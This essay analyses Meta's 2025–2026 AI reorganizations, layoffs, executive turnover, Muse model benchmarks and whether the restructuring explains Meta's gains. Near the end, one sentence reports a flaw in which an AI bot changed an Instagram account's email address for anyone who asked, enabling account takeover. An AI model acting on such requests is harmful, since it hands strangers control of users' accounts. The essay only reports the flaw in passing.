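Wang wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing". Cutting the organization from 3,600 people to 3,000 does reduce the number of possible pairs of people by about 30%, because that number grows roughly with the square of the group's size. But most people in an organization that large never talk to each other, so the layoffs would speed up a decision only if someone who left had a say in it.

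The evidence on that point is thin. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* quoted a new graduate who had started at Meta on August 18, the day before the four-team memo, and lost the job about nine weeks later. This person is unlikely to have held up many decisions, but that is only one case, and Meta may have cut many managers too. In Wang's favor, the company was already discussing the division's size in August, so he did not invent the concern in October to justify the layoffs. TBD Lab was also small by design, which could explain why he didn't cut it.

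Axios reported, without naming a source, that Zuckerberg had become concerned several months earlier that Meta's existing AI efforts were not producing the breakthroughs or performance it needed. According to Axios, this concern led to TBD Lab, the hiring spree and the reorganization. This explanation fits the broad pattern of the layoffs better than Wang's does, since they spared only TBD Lab, which Meta had filled with newcomers. It also fits LeCun's later claim that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4.

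The layoffs were poorly targeted, though, if they were meant as a punishment for Llama 4. GenAI, not FAIR, had built that model, and by October Meta had spread the old Llama staff across several teams. Zuckerberg must have doubted the older organization as a whole, which would make his explanation nearly the same as Wang's. Both men believed in talent density, and someone who does will see most of a large staff as a burden, even if no one on it has done a bad job.

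Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR and one of the people Meta dismissed, pointed to computing power instead. In an interview with the Chinese video channel Silicon Valley 101, reported in The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher*, he said that limited computing resources had caused conflicts inside Meta as language models became the focus of the whole industry. Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up* cited several other insiders who said that FAIR and the product-oriented teams had long competed for processors. Former employees had told Goldman the same about the years before 2025.

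A shortage of processors could plausibly have caused conflict even though Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, because data centers take time to build and a large training run can use all the hardware available. The shortage does not fully explain the layoffs, since Wang could have taken processors away from FAIR's projects without dismissing anyone. But researchers left with little hardware would then have been easier to cut. The shortage is a weaker explanation for the cuts to infrastructure staff, whose job was to make more computing power available.

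Heavy job cuts at FAIR would favor Tian's account, but reports conflict on which teams lost the most jobs. SlashGear, citing The New York Times, reported that the cuts were concentrated in FAIR, while Telegraph.ng's *Meta to cut 600 jobs in Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on the Times and The Wall Street Journal, reported that they fell mainly on product and infrastructure.

Tian also objected to how Meta had treated his group. Before the release of Llama 4, the company had sent people from FAIR to help with the struggling model, and then it dismissed them. He was angry partly because someone had written, in a since-deleted post, that the 600 deserved to go for failing to turn Llama 3 into a reasoning model when DeepSeek had managed it. Tian replied that Meta had discarded him after he did the dirty work.

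He had the stronger argument. DeepSeek had trained versions of Llama 3 on answers written by R1, its own much larger reasoning model, and Meta had no equivalent. Many of the 600 people laid off worked on products or infrastructure, and building a reasoning model had never been their job. Tian's complaint also points to a problem with FAIR's new role. The lab's researchers were supposed to set aside some of their own work to help TBD Lab, but they had just seen colleagues lose their jobs after doing the same for Llama 4.

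### The risk-review cuts and a new head of AI products

On October 23, the day after the MSL layoffs, Meta told employees in its risk organization that it was eliminating jobs there too. These employees reviewed new products for privacy and other risks. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for products, wrote that Meta was moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process. He did not say how many jobs Meta was cutting, but The New York Times put the number at more than 100, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025).

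Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* found it unclear whether the 600 included these jobs. They were almost certainly separate, since Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported them as another round in a different division, and the risk staff answered to Protti, not Wang. The reasons differed as well. Protti said software could now do routine reviews, whereas Wang did not claim AI had replaced anyone in MSL. Fox Business blurred this difference by putting the 600 under a headline about automation replacing human staff.

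The following Monday, October 27, Meta moved Vishal Shah into MSL to lead AI products under Friedman. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) cites a person familiar with an internal memo. Shah had run product at Instagram, then led the metaverse effort, Meta's project to build shared virtual worlds, for four years. He knew how to run large consumer products, as the job required, but like Al-Dahle in 2023 he came to it from the metaverse. Hayes had become responsible for AI products in May and Friedman in June, so Shah was the third executive in five months to take on the work.

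## Did the reorganizations help or harm Meta's AI work?

In November 2025, less than a month after the October layoffs, Yann LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company. He soon became the best-known critic of Zuckerberg's reorganizations. Zuckerberg and Wang gave their fullest defense of the changes the following autumn, when they could cite new models as evidence.

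### LeCun's criticism of Wang

LeCun gave his reasons in a Financial Times interview, summarized in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026). He called Wang, his manager since the summer, "young" and "inexperienced", and complained mainly that Wang had no background in research. He described Meta's new researchers as "completely LLM-pilled" and said large language models were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He also predicted that "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave".

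LeCun was right that Wang had not worked as a researcher. That mattered little for recruiting, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist, could supply scientific judgment. But Wang also led TBD Lab, so he presumably made the final decision on some very expensive technical questions, where his lack of research experience mattered more.

LeCun had his own reasons to be harsh. Zuckerberg had put him under a newcomer less than half his age, and LeCun's new company might benefit if investors came to doubt language models. His "dead end" remark also has little to do with Meta's structure, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all bet on language models too, as had Meta's GenAI unit. If LeCun is right, Zuckerberg hired the wrong researchers for his ultimate goal, but keeping the old organization would not have helped him reach it.

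### Who left in 2025

The prediction of further exits is easier to check, though the early reports were confused. By late August 2025, several outlets had reported that Zuckerberg's expensive recruits were already quitting, among them The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Reports said that Ethan Knight, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal had left TBD Lab. When Field checked with Meta, spokesperson Dave Arnold confirmed only that Knight had left, less than a month after joining. Verma and Agarwal had never started roles at the lab.

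The Decoder said this distinction looked like "PR hair-splitting", and Meta did have an interest in making it. It is still relevant to judging TBD Lab, because one early exit is unremarkable in a group that had just hired so many people, though less so to judging whether Meta could attract and keep researchers in general. People in the industry also told Field that some researchers had turned down offers, particularly from TBD Lab, because they were already well paid and cared more about whether an employer shared their values.

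Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak also left the wider organization that summer. Nayak, Meta's director of product management for generative AI, went to OpenAI. This is arguably better evidence of harm than Knight's exit, because Nayak would have known how Meta's generative AI products worked and which plans had already failed, while Knight left after three weeks and took little knowledge of the company with him.

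Relations between newcomers and established staff were also strained. Some reports put the newcomers' largest pay packages at $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes. The newcomers also received most of the authority, at the expense of executives such as Ahmad Al-Dahle. Meta denied that it had pushed out Chris Cox, the chief product officer. According to *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, the company said Cox "remains heavily involved" in its broader AI work, including recommendation systems. This work is different from the job he lost.

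Some of the newcomers were unhappy too. The Financial Times reported that Zhao had threatened to leave, but he stayed and became chief scientist. LeCun and Yuandong Tian, a research director whom Meta laid off in October, gave the older staff's view on the record. Both came from FAIR, so their accounts are better evidence of the research lab's decline than of how well TBD Lab worked.

### The case for starting again

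Zuckerberg and Wang argue that Zuckerberg could no longer trust the old structure, which had produced Llama 4, to fix that model's shortcomings. They say a small group of people who had built better models elsewhere would need freedom from the old group's plans, code and chain of command.

In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely harshly criticizes Meta's management but accepts part of this argument. He writes that a small team can decide faster and spend less time coordinating, especially if its members are senior, have good judgment, and know the field deeply. His main objections are that a team of three to five people loses much of what it knows when one person leaves, has no cover for holidays and illness, and cannot keep someone on call around the clock. These problems are worse for a team that keeps Instagram running than for one that trains models, so talent density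 could be a good principle for TBD Lab but a bad one for most of Meta.

Zuckerberg and Wang presented the plan as a gamble, and others at Meta were nervous about it. Witman reports that Zuckerberg loosely put the cost at $100 billion or $200 billion and asked Wang whether he was sure the plan would work. At an executive gathering at the end of 2025, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly took Wang aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". So nearly six months after creating MSL, Meta's leaders did not yet know whether the reorganization had helped.

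### How good are the Muse models?

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after Llama 4 and about nine months after Zuckerberg created MSL. Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth version in five months, came out on September 2. Its strongest variant scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent measure that combines several tests. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), only two models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, scored higher.

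This was a large improvement on Llama 4. In June 2025 Zuckerberg had hoped to reach the frontier in about a year, and Meta came close, placing third after fourteen months. However, only Meta's partners could use the variant that earned the score. Gergely, who had no wish to flatter Meta, independently judged Muse Spark "pretty capable", behind Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 but ahead of Google's models.

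On September 8 Meta launched the Muse assistant in the United States, an agent that can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. It became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store and passed 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Sensor Tower figures that Witman cites. These figures show that people were curious about the app and that Meta can get a product noticed, but they don't measure how many people kept using it or how much its popularity owed to the quality of the model.

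Muse Wonder followed on October 12, and Meta called it the lab's first frontier-class model. The French trade publication LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) found that on paper Muse Wonder and a companion model, Wonder Full, matched Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but did not beat Opus 5.5. It considered the pricing and the lack of support for business customers weaknesses. "Frontier-class" is a fair description if the term includes models that are competitive with those of the leading companies but not equal to the best of them.

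Cost is a problem for Muse Wonder too. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gave it a score of 44, at $6.95 per task. (The index seems to have changed its scale since September, so this should not be read as a fall from Muse Spark's 62.) Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released in November, scored 36 for about a fiftieth of the cost. It tied with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, although the two have different strengths:

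| Measure | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 36 | 36 |
| Cost per task | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (agentic coding) | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (agentic coding) | 27.2% | 34.9% |
| Coding Agent Index, each in its maker's own tool | 46 | 37 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 21.1% | 34.7% |

Muse Ember's accuracy on knowledge questions was low mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. Its hallucination rate was half that of Haiku 5.5. A cheap, cautious model may be worth more to Meta than Muse Wonder, which scores slightly higher, because the company gives AI features away to an enormous number of people and would struggle to do that at $6.95 a task.

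These results are strong evidence that the reorganizations did not wreck Meta's ability to build language models. In 2026 Meta competed with the leading companies more successfully than it had with Llama 4. But it did not overtake Anthropic, and its best models are too recent for anyone to know whether it can keep up.

### Turnover and restructuring in 2026

The people involved kept changing. On September 9, the day after the Muse launch, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of TBD Lab's most prominent hires, was leaving after about a year there. The report's only source, who was unnamed, said he had delayed his departure until Meta had launched Muse successfully. His reason for leaving is unclear, but if he waited for the launch, he probably wasn't leaving because the project had failed.

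Two weeks earlier, Meta had hired Luke Metz, who would report to Wang. Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, the startup Tulloch had cofounded, then returned to OpenAI in early 2026 before moving to Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). LeCun's prediction of more exits was correct but not very informative, because leading researchers change employers so often. For the same reason, a few well-known departures cannot show that Meta's reorganizations drove people away. Comparing departure rates at Meta and its rivals would be a much better test.

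Zuckerberg extended the idea of talent density to the rest of the company. In January 2026 he and his deputies drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. According to a Reuters investigation that Gergely quotes, AI would take over much of Meta's daily work, under smaller "talent-dense" groups of staff, and many teams could shrink by 60%. In May, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and moved about 7,000 others to AI work, largely in a new division called Applied AI. It had been planning another round of cuts for November but stopped just before the May layoffs. Reuters reported that employees were by then in "open revolt". In *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, Stan (2026) attributed the cancellation to AI agents that had performed worse than Meta hoped. Both may have influenced the decision.

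Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, admitted in an internal memo that Meta had done an "atrocious job" of rolling out the changes, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*, which cites Wired. *Meta lays off thousands, monitors workers, increases the snack budget* (Weisberger, 2026) reports that he also told employees morale was "probably one of the worst it's ever been". In June Zuckerberg wrote to staff that "we've made mistakes and will almost certainly make more". In the same memo, which Reuters saw and BNN Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg says Meta made ‘mistakes’ in AI workforce shift* (2026) covered, he promised to reduce the number of people each manager supervised, which was reportedly as high as 50 in Applied AI. By September Meta was asking some of the division's staff whether they wanted to manage people again, according to a Business Insider report cited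 in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). The switch was voluntary, and some people in the division had been managers before Meta moved them there.

The Muse models kept improving despite these troubles, and Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder both came out after the May layoffs. TBD Lab may have been insulated from the disruption, as it had been from the October 2025 cuts, and the damage may have appeared elsewhere. Gergely reports that infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work, much of it labeling data, and that some teams struggled after losing people with critical knowledge. He connects this with a series of outages and with a security flaw that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. He doesn't prove the connection, but one would expect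 such failures from a team that has just lost the people who understood its system.

### Why the results don't isolate the effect of reorganizing

Meta did better after the reorganizations, but it changed too many things at once for this to show that the new structure was responsible. The most obvious other change was in spending. Witman puts Meta's capital spending for 2025 at $72.2 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), published in October, gives the latest forecast for 2026 as $135 billion to $145 billion, nearly twice as much. In the third quarter, Meta spent $34.9 billion, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative $2.1 billion. Some of this spending pays for computing power for advertising and recommendations rather than for training Muse. But more processors allow larger training runs and many more experiments under almost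 any structure.

Money cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Meta was already spending heavily when it trained Llama 4. The researchers Zuckerberg hired in 2025 are at least as plausible a cause. Most of the eleven he named in June had already worked on reasoning models, and they might have built a good one at Meta no matter who reported to whom.

The researchers might not have come without the reorganization. Zuckerberg would have found it hard to persuade people to leave successful labs for jobs in GenAI under the managers responsible for Llama 4. His offer included a new lab with a new leader, its own goals and plenty of computing power. If so, the new structure helped Meta mainly by attracting the researchers, and it makes little sense to measure its contribution separately from theirs.

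Chance may have played a part too. Zuckerberg reorganized after Meta's worst release, and a very bad result is usually partly bad luck, so the next one is likely to be better even if nothing changes. GenAI had built the well-regarded Llama 3.1 less than a year before Llama 4. It might have recovered with different technical choices and another year of work, particularly since DeepSeek had published much about how to train a reasoning model. Wang dissolved the team after four months, so nobody can know whether it would have recovered.

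The success of Muse is fairly good evidence that creating TBD Lab helped, but much weaker evidence that the October layoffs or FAIR's new role did. In June 2025 Zuckerberg had planned to keep the Llama teams working alongside the new lab, and Meta could have done so for longer than seven weeks. The remaining Llama staff would have needed money and processors, but perhaps not enough to keep TBD Lab from building Muse.

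Any harm to FAIR will also take longer to see. A team that trains a language model can be judged by that model within a year, but long-term research may take five or ten years to become useful. If LeCun is right about language models, Meta may eventually need the kind of research that he left the company to pursue.
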